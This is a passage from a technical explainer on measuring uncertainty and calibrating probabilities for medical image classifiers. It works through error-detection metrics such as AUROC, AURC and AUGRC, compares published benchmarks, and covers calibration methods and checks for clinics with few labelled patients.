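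Mutual information can be close to zero even when an image is unlike the training data. If all five networks trained on moles from backs and arms, they may agree about a fingernail and still be wrong. The share of entropy that is mutual information also depends on the method, not only on the images. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) applied several methods to the same skin lesions. Mutual information made up 39% of the entropy with Monte Carlo dropout, 16% with an ensemble and about 3% with DropConnect, a relative of dropout that switches off weights instead of units.

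Mutual information alone is a poor guide for choosing referrals. If the model's averaged probabilities are accurate, it has about a 45% chance of being wrong on either image in the table. Ranking by mutual information would place the first image among the safest in the clinic, whereas a clinic using total entropy would refer both. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that neither component of total entropy consistently detected errors better than the total did. Separating the components is more useful after referral, when a developer wants to know whether the image needs a better photograph or the training set needs more cases of that kind.

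### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to produce both kinds of uncertainty in one run. As Gheiji and colleagues explain, its output describes a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. In the common version, the network assigns each diagnosis an amount of evidence $e_k$ of zero or more, and the probabilities and uncertainty score are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1)$$

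Evidence of 4, 1 and 0 for three skin diagnoses gives probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 and an uncertainty of 0.375. Evidence of 49, 19 and 9 gives the same probabilities but one-tenth of the uncertainty. In principle, the network can therefore distinguish an ambiguous image from one unlike anything it trained on.

Training labels record the correct diagnosis, but not how much evidence the network should assign to it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that the losses proposed for evidential networks don't reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reached the same conclusion for a broader class of models, using theory and experiments. An evidential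 score might still rank errors well on a particular task, but a clinic shouldn't read it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *CUPID* (2026), both an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout detected errors better on skin lesions than on glaucoma images.

The methods differ more in computing cost than in their need for labels.

| Method | Networks to train | Runs per image | Other requirements |
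| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax probability or entropy | 1 | 1 | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | About 20–30 | Dropout in the network |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | One per altered copy, often 20 | Alterations that don't affect the diagnosis |
| Deep ensemble | Usually 5 | One per network | Storage for all the networks |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | A special output and training loss |

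A clinic that uses a frozen foundation model can avoid much of this computation by limiting dropout or the ensemble to the last layer, because the large network then has to process each image only once. Test-time augmentation still requires running the whole network on every altered copy.

### Testing a score on ten cases

Suppose the clinic's model classifies ten labelled patients and gets eight right. The clinic sorts the patients from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest, and the two misclassified patients come fourth and ninth. An ideal score would have put them ninth and tenth.

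One way to grade this ranking is the AUROC for detecting errors (AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}})$$

Two wrong answers and eight right ones make 16 pairs. The wrong answer in fourth place scores higher than three of the right answers, and the one in ninth place scores higher than seven. That makes 10 correct pairs out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.625. A useless score gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1. (Medical papers more often use AUROC for how well a model separates diseased from healthy patients. A model can do well on that and badly on detecting its own errors.)

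A clinic also wants to know how many errors remain after it refers the uncertain cases. The table shows the results of accepting the cases one at a time, starting with the most certain.

| Cases accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk (wrong ÷ accepted) | Generalized risk (wrong ÷ all ten) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
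| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.2 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, which here means the acceptance rate. With so few cases, the curve jumps around. The clinic's error rate would be 25% if it accepted four patients and 12.5% if it accepted eight.

The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the average selective risk over evenly spaced acceptance rates. With $e_j = 1$ if the case in place $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, the AURC for $N$ cases is

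$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

For the ten patients, the area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of the selective-risk column, or 0.131. Lower is better: a random order would give 0.2 on average, the same as the model's error rate, and the ideal order would give 0.031.

### What AURC mixes together

AURC depends on both how many mistakes the model makes and how well the score ranks them. Suppose a second model gets nine of the same ten patients right, and its one mistake is in sixth place. Its AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56, so its score is worse at detecting errors than the first model's. But its AURC is 0.065, half the first model's, because it makes fewer mistakes.

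This also happens with real images. In the skin lesion study, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower AURC than the plain softmax baseline (0.014 against 0.016) when predicting whether a lesion was malignant. Its AUROC for detecting errors was slightly worse (0.877 against 0.881), but it classified 92.7% of the lesions correctly, compared with 91.1% for the baseline. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, warn about this problem especially for ensembles, which are usually more accurate than single networks. They therefore compared scores by AUROC and by the share of correct predictions that a clinic would have to refer in order to catch 80% of the errors.

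AURC also weights the most confident errors heavily. In the ten-case example, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to AURC, while moving one from tenth place to ninth adds only 0.011. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights for a large population. An error on a case that is more confident than a share $G$ of all cases has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, and these weights average 1 over all cases. An error more confident than 99% of cases has a weight of 4.6, and one at the median confidence has a weight of 0.7.

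Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all the cases, including the referred ones. The area under that curve is called AUGRC. Moving an error up one place always adds the same amount to it, 0.01 in the ten-case example. It also has a simple relation to accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for detecting errors:

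$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the first model, this is $0.375 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$. The generalized-risk column gives the same area if the curve starts at zero and straight lines join its points. The second model gets 0.045, so AUGRC also favours the more accurate model. Traub and colleagues intend this because fewer mistakes make a safer system, but the formula shows how accuracy and ranking each contribute.

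The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image collections, one of them medical, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On a collection of everyday photographs, AURC ranked Monte Carlo dropout above a method that was both more accurate and better at ranking errors. That method scored worse because it made a few very confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Medical datasets have many disputed labels, so AURC could easily underrate a good score because of wrong labels.

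AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it ignores accuracy. A model could improve its AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to detect. AUROC can also be high when errors are rare and most of the referred cases are correctly classified. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues therefore also report average precision, which summarises how many of the highest-scoring cases are errors. A random score has an average precision equal to the error rate. A developer who reports accuracy, AUROC and the whole risk–coverage curve gives a clinic most of what it needs to compare two systems.

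### Do the expensive scores rank errors better?

Early medical studies tested a narrow range of methods. Leibig et al. (2017) and Band et al. (2021) tested Bayesian methods such as Monte Carlo dropout on photographs of diabetic eye disease. Bernhardt et al. then compared nine scores on six kinds of medical images, from chest X-rays to breast ultrasound, and found that none consistently detected errors better than the plain softmax probability. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) similarly found that the softmax score performed best overall in a large comparison that also included changes in the data.

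Recent results are somewhat more favourable to the methods that need more computation, though mostly on measures other than error ranking. Koole and colleagues pooled about 92,000 skin images from 18 sources and compared a softmax baseline with five other methods on about 5,900 test images. The ensemble was the best calibrated by a wide margin, with an expected calibration error of 1.3% against 3.5% for softmax, but its AUROC for detecting errors was only slightly higher, at 0.889 against 0.881. Monte Carlo dropout may have been at a disadvantage because it used only five runs per image, whereas the brain tumour study needed 20 to 30. In that study, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did about equally well, and neither was best across all tasks and measures.

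The methods probably perform alike because they mostly flag the same images as uncertain. When the methods ranked the skin lesions by entropy, the correlation between any two rankings was between 0.54 and 0.91. One of the rankings closest to the ensemble's came from a score that takes little compute and is based on the distance to typical examples of each class. Referring the 20% of images with the highest ensemble entropy cut the error rate from 7.4% on all images to 2.5% on the rest, so the referred images included about 73% of the errors.

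The remaining errors are harder to catch. For each method, Koole and colleagues sorted the images by how many of the other four methods got them wrong. Entropy rose with that number at first but fell for images that all four got wrong, and overconfidence was highest on those images. They call these images misleading, in contrast to ambiguous ones. Many harmless lesions with very low entropy had a measurement marker beside them, which suggests that the networks had learned to treat the marker as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Clinicians add a marker when a lesion seems worth measuring, so this shortcut could lead the networks to label harmful lesions harmless with high confidence. Averaging more networks wouldn't help if they had all learned the same shortcut.

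### The retinal benchmark

In the broadest comparison so far, *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) combined 32 public datasets totalling more than 242,000 retinal photographs, labelled for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma or age-related macular degeneration (AMD). They froze two pretrained networks, the general-purpose DINOv2 and RETFound-Green, which was trained on retinal photographs, and fitted a new last layer for each disease. A third version used DINOv2 with focal loss, a training loss that puts more weight on difficult images.

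The table gives the AURC for each combination, with the lowest in bold.

| Model and disease | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Test-time augmentation | Ensemble, total entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, AMD | 0.126 | 0.128 | **0.052** | 0.142 | 0.172 |
| DINOv2, diabetic retinopathy | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | **0.165** | 0.216 |
| DINOv2, glaucoma | 0.078 | 0.078 | **0.042** | 0.078 | 0.132 |
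| RETFound-Green, AMD | 0.162 | 0.152 | **0.072** | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| RETFound-Green, diabetic retinopathy | **0.153** | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.212 |
| RETFound-Green, glaucoma | 0.055 | 0.056 | **0.053** | 0.057 | 0.090 |
| Focal loss, AMD | **0.122** | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.171 |
| Focal loss, diabetic retinopathy | **0.163** | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.164 | 0.274 |
| Focal loss, glaucoma | **0.072** | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.177 |

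Test-time augmentation, with 20 altered copies per photograph, produced the largest gains and some of the largest losses. With DINOv2, it cut AURC by more than half for AMD and by nearly half for glaucoma. The share of photographs that the model could classify at a 5% error rate rose from 4.7% to 57.3% for AMD and from 43.7% to 60.8% for glaucoma. A clinic couldn't count on these shares, because they come from thresholds chosen on the test labels. For diabetic retinopathy, augmentation made AURC worse with all three models, most of all with focal loss, where it rose from 0.163 to 0.267. No model could classify more than 6% of the diabetic retinopathy photographs at a 5% error rate with any method.

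Some of the gains may come from better predictions instead of better ranking. Jebeli and colleagues report neither AUROC for detecting errors nor AUGRC, so their results don't separate the two. With DINOv2 on AMD, averaging over the altered copies also improved the Brier score from 0.156 to 0.112, which suggests that the predictions got better. With RETFound-Green on AMD, augmentation cut AURC from 0.162 to 0.072, but the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones fell from 0.883 to 0.810. AMD is rare in the collection, so a model that calls more eyes healthy could make fewer mistakes overall and still miss more disease. Because AURC counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally, a clinic that looked only at AURC wouldn't notice the additional missed cases.

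The results for ensembles probably understate what full ensembles can do. All five members shared one frozen network. Only the last layer was trained separately for each member, with different starting weights and a different split between training and validation images. A single layer with the usual training loss has essentially one best solution for a given set of images, so the starting weights make little difference, and the members could hardly differ in which image features they used. Five fully separate networks might have learned different features. The benchmark is still a fair test for a clinic that plans to use a frozen foundation model and wants an ensemble that needs little compute.

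The method of combining the varied predictions into a score also mattered. Mutual information had a higher (worse) AURC than total entropy in all nine rows, as one would expect if many errors come from ambiguous images on which the members agree. The standard deviation of the five predictions was also worse than the softmax score in every row. Jebeli and colleagues used the standard deviation for Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation too, which may explain some of the comparisons those two methods lost. The entropy of the averaged prediction might have done better.

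### Pap smears and a two-network ensemble

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested an ensemble on a dataset closer in size to what a clinic might have. They used 917 images of single cervical cells, labelled normal or abnormal, and averaged the probabilities of two fully fine-tuned networks with different designs. In five-fold cross-validation, the ensemble made 25 errors, compared with 31 for the better single network. Average AURC fell from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and was lower for the ensemble in every fold.

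Most of this drop seems to come from better ranking. If the ensemble had made a fifth fewer errors, with the rest spread over the ranking as before, AURC would have fallen only to about 0.0036. Albzour and Lam kept the images used for temperature scaling separate from the test images, so leakage between the two sets can't explain the result. Together with the agreement across folds, this is reasonable evidence that two different networks ranked errors better than one on these images.

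Albzour and Lam highlight that the ensemble could accept 72.8% of images before its first error, compared with 18.3% for the single network. This is weak evidence about how a screening programme would fare. One confident mistake by the single network determines the lower figure, and the folds overlap in their training images. The dataset also has almost three abnormal cells for every normal one, whereas normal cells are the majority in a screening population. A screening clinic might reasonably prefer the single network, because it missed 10 abnormal cells where the ensemble missed 14, and it was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 2.5% against 3.4%.

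### Choosing a score with few labels

A small clinic can rarely tell which of these scores works best on its own patients. If its model is wrong about 20 of 200 labelled patients, and a score detects those errors with an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.88. Cross-validation within the 600 training patients would supply about 60 errors and narrow the interval to roughly 0.68 to 0.82. Comparing two scores on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of their difference, but the difference is typically small. When Hauke and colleagues added Monte Carlo dropout to the ordinary prediction on chest X-rays, AUROC for detecting errors rose only from 0.74 to 0.77, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.014 to 0.033.

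The softmax score is therefore a sensible default. Test-time augmentation is worth trying next because it needs no new training and sometimes helps a lot, but the clinic should adopt it only if cross-validation shows that it clearly reduces errors among accepted cases without missing more disease. If the clinic can fine-tune several complete networks, an ensemble may improve accuracy and, in some studies, calibration, even if it ranks errors no better than softmax does.

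## Calibrating probabilities with a few hundred labels

Doctors who act on a model's probabilities need them to be calibrated. Developers usually try to calibrate them by fitting a small correction to the model's outputs on the calibration set, without changing the trained network. The clinic in the running example has 200 calibration patients, 40 with the disease, which is enough to fit one or two parameters but probably not dozens.

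### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. For the skin photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1.5 scales the logits to 1.33, 0.67 and 0. The exponentials are 3.79, 1.95 and 1, which sum to 6.74, so the probabilities become 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

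The developer chooses the $T$ that minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, over the $n$ calibration cases:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses, and on each of the 200 calibration images the predicted diagnosis has a logit 4 higher than the other. The confidence is then always 0.98. If the model gets 170 images right, or 85%, the best temperature lowers the confidence to 0.85. That requires a logit gap of $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$, so $T = 4/1.73 = 2.3$.

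Another 200 patients from the same population would usually give an accuracy between 80% and 90%, and a temperature between 1.8 and 2.9. With 20 patients, both vary much more. If the model got 14 right, the temperature would be 4.7. It would get all 20 right about one time in 25, and the loss would then keep falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the software would stop at the edge of its search range. Something like this may have happened in Koyun's tests with 30 validation tiles, where the temperature hit the limit in nearly half the settings.

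### Corrections with more parameters

A temperature leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct a model that calls disease too often. Platt scaling can. It applies when there are two outcomes, and it fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $z$ is the disease logit minus the no-disease logit, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z)}}$$

Here $\beta$ corresponds to $1/T$, and $\alpha$ raises or lowers every patient's predicted probability of disease. Some developers use the model's probability in place of $z$, but then no values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leave an already calibrated model unchanged. Beta calibration fits three parameters and avoids this problem.

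Calibration can improve classification by moving patients across the 0.5 line, but only for a clinic that uses 0.5 as its cut-off. In *Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?*, Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2021) tested three calibration methods on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Calibration significantly improved classification at a cut-off of 0.5, but not at a cut-off chosen from the precision–recall curve. Platt scaling normally keeps patients in the same order, so a clinic that sets its own threshold gains little beyond more meaningful probabilities.

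Vector scaling extends the idea to $K$ diagnoses, with a multiplier and a constant for each:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j z_j + b_j}}$$

Some versions leave out the constants. Dirichlet calibration goes further and lets every logit influence every diagnosis.

Isotonic regression converts scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases, rather than a fixed formula. It sorts the calibration cases by score, assigns each a value of 1 for disease or 0 for no disease, and averages neighbouring values wherever they would decrease. Suppose four patients have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and all but the second have the disease. Their outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 1, and averaging the first two gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Every future patient with a score of 0.8 or more would then get a probability of 100%, based on only two patients.

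| Method | Fitted numbers | With 8 diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | For two outcomes only |
| Beta calibration | 3 | For two outcomes only |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 16 |
| Dirichlet calibration | $K^2 + K$ | 72 |
| Isotonic regression | Up to one step per calibration case | One staircase per diagnosis |

Each extra number that has to be fitted makes the correction more likely to fit chance patterns in the calibration set. The problem is worst for rare diseases, because vector scaling must set two numbers for each diagnosis, however few cases there are. The validation set in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) had 743 skin images, all of which could be used to fit a single temperature, but only seven showed a dermatofibroma, a benign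 growth.

### How many labels are enough

Published advice on how many labels calibration needs differs by a factor of ten. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues, 2020) puts the minimum at about 1,000 to 2,000 calibration cases, especially for methods like isotonic regression. For smaller datasets, it proposes fitting the correction to pooled cross-validation predictions from many random splits of the training data. This helped most with random forests and naive Bayes on tables of measurements, so it is weaker evidence for image networks.

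*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* gives a much lower figure of 100 to 200 labels. The researchers cut their calibration sets to between 10 and 400 labels and refitted the corrections at each size. Their own correction is a form of Platt scaling with three fitted parameters and a second input that measures how likely the image is not to support the answer. As few as 10 to 25 labels gave most of the benefit. The finding concerns visual question answering and may not carry over to image classifiers.

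The models in that study were also extremely overconfident. When they stated their own confidence on open-ended questions, the average ECE across the mid-sized models was 42%, and Platt scaling cut it to 4%. A crude correction helps a lot when the starting error is that large. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 10 labels has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points from 200 labels and 1.1 points from 1,000. A clinic with 200 labels can therefore correct a model that is 15 points overconfident, but may not improve a frozen medical network that starts only 3 points off.

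### Two probabilities for one patient

A corrected probability of 0.4 doesn't show whether it is based on five patients or 500. Venn–Abers prediction gives a lower and an upper probability, and the gap between them widens when labels are scarce. For each new patient, the software runs isotonic regression on the calibration set twice, once with the patient added as healthy and once with the patient added as diseased. The fitted value at the patient's score is the lower probability, $p_0$, in the healthy run and the upper probability, $p_1$, in the diseased run.

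One of the two assumed labels must be true. The method guarantees that the probability from the run with that label is calibrated if the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Nobody knows at prediction time which run that is, so the pair is most useful when the two values are close.

Suppose a model gives only three scores, low, medium and high. Of the 200 calibration patients, 140 have a low score, of whom 10 are diseased; 50 have a medium score, of whom 20 are diseased; and 10 have a high score, all of whom are diseased. For a new patient with a medium score, the lower probability is 20/51 and the upper probability is 21/51. The table repeats this for calibration sets of other sizes with the same proportions.

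| Calibration patients | With a medium score | Diseased among those | Lower probability | Upper probability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.091 |
| 200 | 50 | 20 | 0.392 | 0.412 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 0.398 | 0.402 | 0.004 |

Most models give almost every patient a different score, so isotonic regression forms the groups. Where few calibration patients have similar scores, the groups can be very small and the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ much wider. A clinic that needs a single probability can use $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$, which gives 0.43 for the set of 20 patients and 0.40 for the set of 200. This formula moves the estimate towards 0.5 when the gap is wide.

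If 20 of 50 patients in a group have the disease, the Venn–Abers pair is 39% and 41%, but the 95% confidence interval for the group's true disease rate is about 28% to 54%. The gap between the pair is not a confidence interval, and a doctor who saw only the pair could easily think the estimate is far more precise than it is.

### Checking the result

The clinic should check its corrected probabilities on the 200 test patients. A reliability diagram sorts them into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. In a bin with an average confidence of 0.92 where 17 of 20 answers are right, the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.07. The ECE is the average gap over $B$ bins, weighted by the number of cases $n_b$ in each:

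$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The measured calibration error depends on how the developer draws the bins. When the visual-question study applied Platt scaling to stated confidence on closed-ended (such as yes-or-no) questions, the average error was 4% with bins of equal width and 11% with bins holding equal numbers of cases. Its researchers preferred bins with equal numbers because, with equal widths, most of an overconfident model's predictions fall into a few bins near 1 and the other bins are almost empty.

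The Brier score needs no bins. For disease or no disease, with $y_i = 1$ for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A predicted risk of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors in the Brier score if the patient has the disease and 0.64 if not. The score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell patients with and without the disease apart. A model that gives everybody a 20% risk, in a clinic where 20% have the disease, has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, but it is useless because it can't tell patients apart. If a correction keeps patients in the same order, though, a lower Brier score on the same test patients is good evidence of better calibration. Alasalmi and colleagues also use the logarithmic loss, which penalizes single confident mistakes more. A predicted risk of 0.001 for a patient who turns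 out to have the disease adds 6.9 to the sum for the logarithmic loss and just under 1 to the sum for the Brier score.

Medical statisticians often report a calibration slope and intercept instead. They fit a straight line between the predicted log-odds and the log-odds of what happened:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Perfect calibration gives an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 95% have a true risk of 81%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk of 19%. Statisticians usually estimate the intercept separately with the slope fixed at 1, so that it shows whether the risks are too high or too low on average. If the predicted risks of the 200 test patients add up to 50 and only 40 have the disease, the intercept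 is negative. (The formula is the same as for Platt scaling, so Platt scaling amounts to measuring the slope and intercept on the calibration set and applying them as a correction.)

### A perfect model with an ECE of 7%

With 200 test patients, the ECE is far from zero even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, and the clinic sorts the patients into ten bins of 20 with a true accuracy near 80% in each. The model should get 16 right per bin, but chance moves the observed accuracy with a standard deviation of

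$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} = 0.089$$

The average distance from the true value, ignoring sign, is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, or 0.07. Because the ECE ignores the sign too, a lucky bin doesn't cancel an unlucky one, and the ECE comes out at about 0.07. It would usually fall between 0.04 and 0.10. For bins of equal size and an accuracy of $a$, the ECE that chance alone produces is roughly

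$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)B}{n}}$$

So if the clinic measures an ECE of 7% on 200 patients, it has no evidence that its model is miscalibrated. It also has no good reason to prefer a model with an ECE of 5% to one with 8%.

Using five bins of 40 patients lowers the chance part of the calibration error to about 0.05, but wide bins can hide real errors because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel. With 1,000 patients split into ten bins, the chance part would fall to 0.03.

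A simulation is more informative. The clinic can randomly mark each patient's prediction right or wrong, using the model's stated confidence as the probability that it is right, then compute the ECE and repeat this 1,000 times. The results show the range of ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get on these patients. If the real ECE lies inside that range, the test has not detected any miscalibration.

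It is also possible to subtract the bias. This works best on squared gaps, where the corrected value for each bin is

$$(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{accuracy}_b(1-\text{accuracy}_b)}{n_b - 1}$$

For a bin of 20 predictions, 16 of them correct, with an average confidence of 0.9, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0084, so chance could account for most of the gap. Subtracting the correction will make some bins negative, so the clinic should average over all bins before taking a square root.

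The bootstrap draws 200 patients from the test set with replacement, many times, and recomputes the measure each time. This gives reasonable intervals for the slope, the intercept and the Brier score. It is less reliable for the ECE, because each redraw adds new chance variation to that already in the test set. For the perfectly calibrated model above, the redrawn ECEs would average about 0.10, even further from the true value of zero.

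With few labels, the slope and intercept are usually the better summary because they use all 200 patients to estimate two numbers, but these estimates are also imprecise. If 40 of the 200 are diseased and the model separates the groups moderately well, the 95% interval for the slope is roughly the estimate plus or minus 0.35. A straight line can also miss errors that a reliability diagram would show, such as poor calibration only among patients with the highest predicted risks.

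### Calibrating during training

Some methods try to produce good probabilities during training instead of correcting them afterwards. *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh, 2026) compared the two approaches on CT scans of 809 nodules, using seven network designs trained in four ways. The baseline used ordinary focal loss. Two methods measured uncertainty on the validation set, one with Monte Carlo dropout and the other with an evidential network, and gave more training weight to the class with lower accuracy and higher uncertainty. The fourth method added a smooth version of the ECE to the loss.

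Averaged over the seven designs, the baseline had the lowest ECE both before and after temperature scaling.

| Training method | Average ECE before temperature scaling | Average ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focal loss only | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| Class weights from Monte Carlo dropout | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| Evidential network with class weights | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| ECE term in the loss | 11.9% | 10.7% |

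Tripodi and colleagues conclude that training with uncertainty substantially improves calibration, and for some designs their results support this. After temperature scaling, evidential training gave a calibration error of 2.7% on one network, against 5.6% for the baseline, but 20.1% on another, against 5.8%. They also credit dropout-guided training with reductions of 56% and 59% on two networks, but these figures compare each network before and after temperature scaling, so they don't measure what the training method added. Before scaling, dropout-guided training had a higher error than the baseline on one of the two networks (11.9% against 8.7%) and a lower error on the other (10.6% against 12.8%).

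The test set had only about 121 nodules. With five equally filled bins and 83% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 6%, the same as the baseline's average after scaling. The study therefore can't establish a ranking of the four methods. Its results also don't justify longer training, and dropout-guided training took 50% to 150% longer than the baseline on the designs with reported times.

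Tripodi and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising the ECE on the validation set, another 121 or so nodules, which they had already used to set the class weights. An ECE from so few cases is mostly noise, which may be why temperature scaling made some networks worse, in one case raising the ECE from 11.2% to 14.3%. The logarithmic loss needs no bins and is a safer quantity to minimise.

Xu and colleagues took a different approach, which they tested with scarce data. Their networks learn a mean and a spread for each weight, and the final prediction is the average of 80 runs with different random weights. They also add a term, based on how entropy relates to confidence, to the training loss. With five grades of disease and a confidence of 0.6, for example, the entropy is 0.67 if one other grade has all the remaining probability and 1.23 if the other four share it equally. The term pushes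 right answers towards a confidence above 0.9 and the lowest possible entropy, and wrong answers towards a confidence below 0.9 and the highest possible entropy.

The scarce-data test used a quarter of the training and validation images from a collection of 3,662 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. This left about 730 images for training and 90 for validation, and the 367 test images were the same as before. The new term raised accuracy from 70% to 76% and raised the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain from 0.68 to 0.76. With all the data, the accuracy gain was smaller, from 80% to 81%.

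It is much less clear whether calibration improved. Xu and colleagues give no ECE for the retinal network without the new term. The share they report depends on a fixed cut-off for what counts as certain, and the new term lowered the entropy of both right and wrong answers. In the scarce-data test, average entropy fell from 0.56 to 0.26 for right answers and from 1.20 to 0.82 for wrong ones, so the gap between them shrank. The term also has a different aim from calibration. If 70% of a group of similar-looking patients have the disease, a calibrated model gives all of them a probability of 0.7, including those for whom the diagnosis turns out to be right.

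After training, Xu and colleagues fitted two temperatures, one for confident predictions and one for the rest. This lowered the ECE from 9.5% to 7.9% in the scarce-data test, but they did not try a single temperature on those images. They tried both methods on chest X-rays, with 8,483 test images. A single temperature lowered the ECE from 0.56% to 0.39%, while two temperatures raised it to 1.00% because Xu and colleagues had fitted the pair to an entropy target of their own.

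Lower calibration error doesn't guarantee better detection of errors either. In the nodule study, the method with an ECE term detected errors best on the 809 nodules, with an average AUROC of 0.70, and worst on a second nodule collection, with 0.58. For a clinic with 600 training patients, ordinary training followed by temperature scaling is the sensible choice, because the alternatives add settings that need tuning, which also uses labels.

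### When experts disagree about the label

All these methods assume that each image has one correct label. If a biopsy settles the diagnosis, the clinic should calibrate against the biopsy. Often the only label is an expert's reading, and experts disagree. Tripodi and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty with their 809 nodules by averaging the scores of four radiologists and leaving out every nodule with an average near the middle. Their results therefore provide little evidence about calibration on nodules that radiologists find hard to judge.

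Tao and colleagues define calibration for such cases by the share of readers who would choose each label. If 70% of dermatologists would call a lesion melanoma, a calibrated model gives melanoma a probability of 0.7. The 0.7 is the chance that a randomly chosen dermatologist would say melanoma, which may be quite different from the chance that a biopsy finds cancer.

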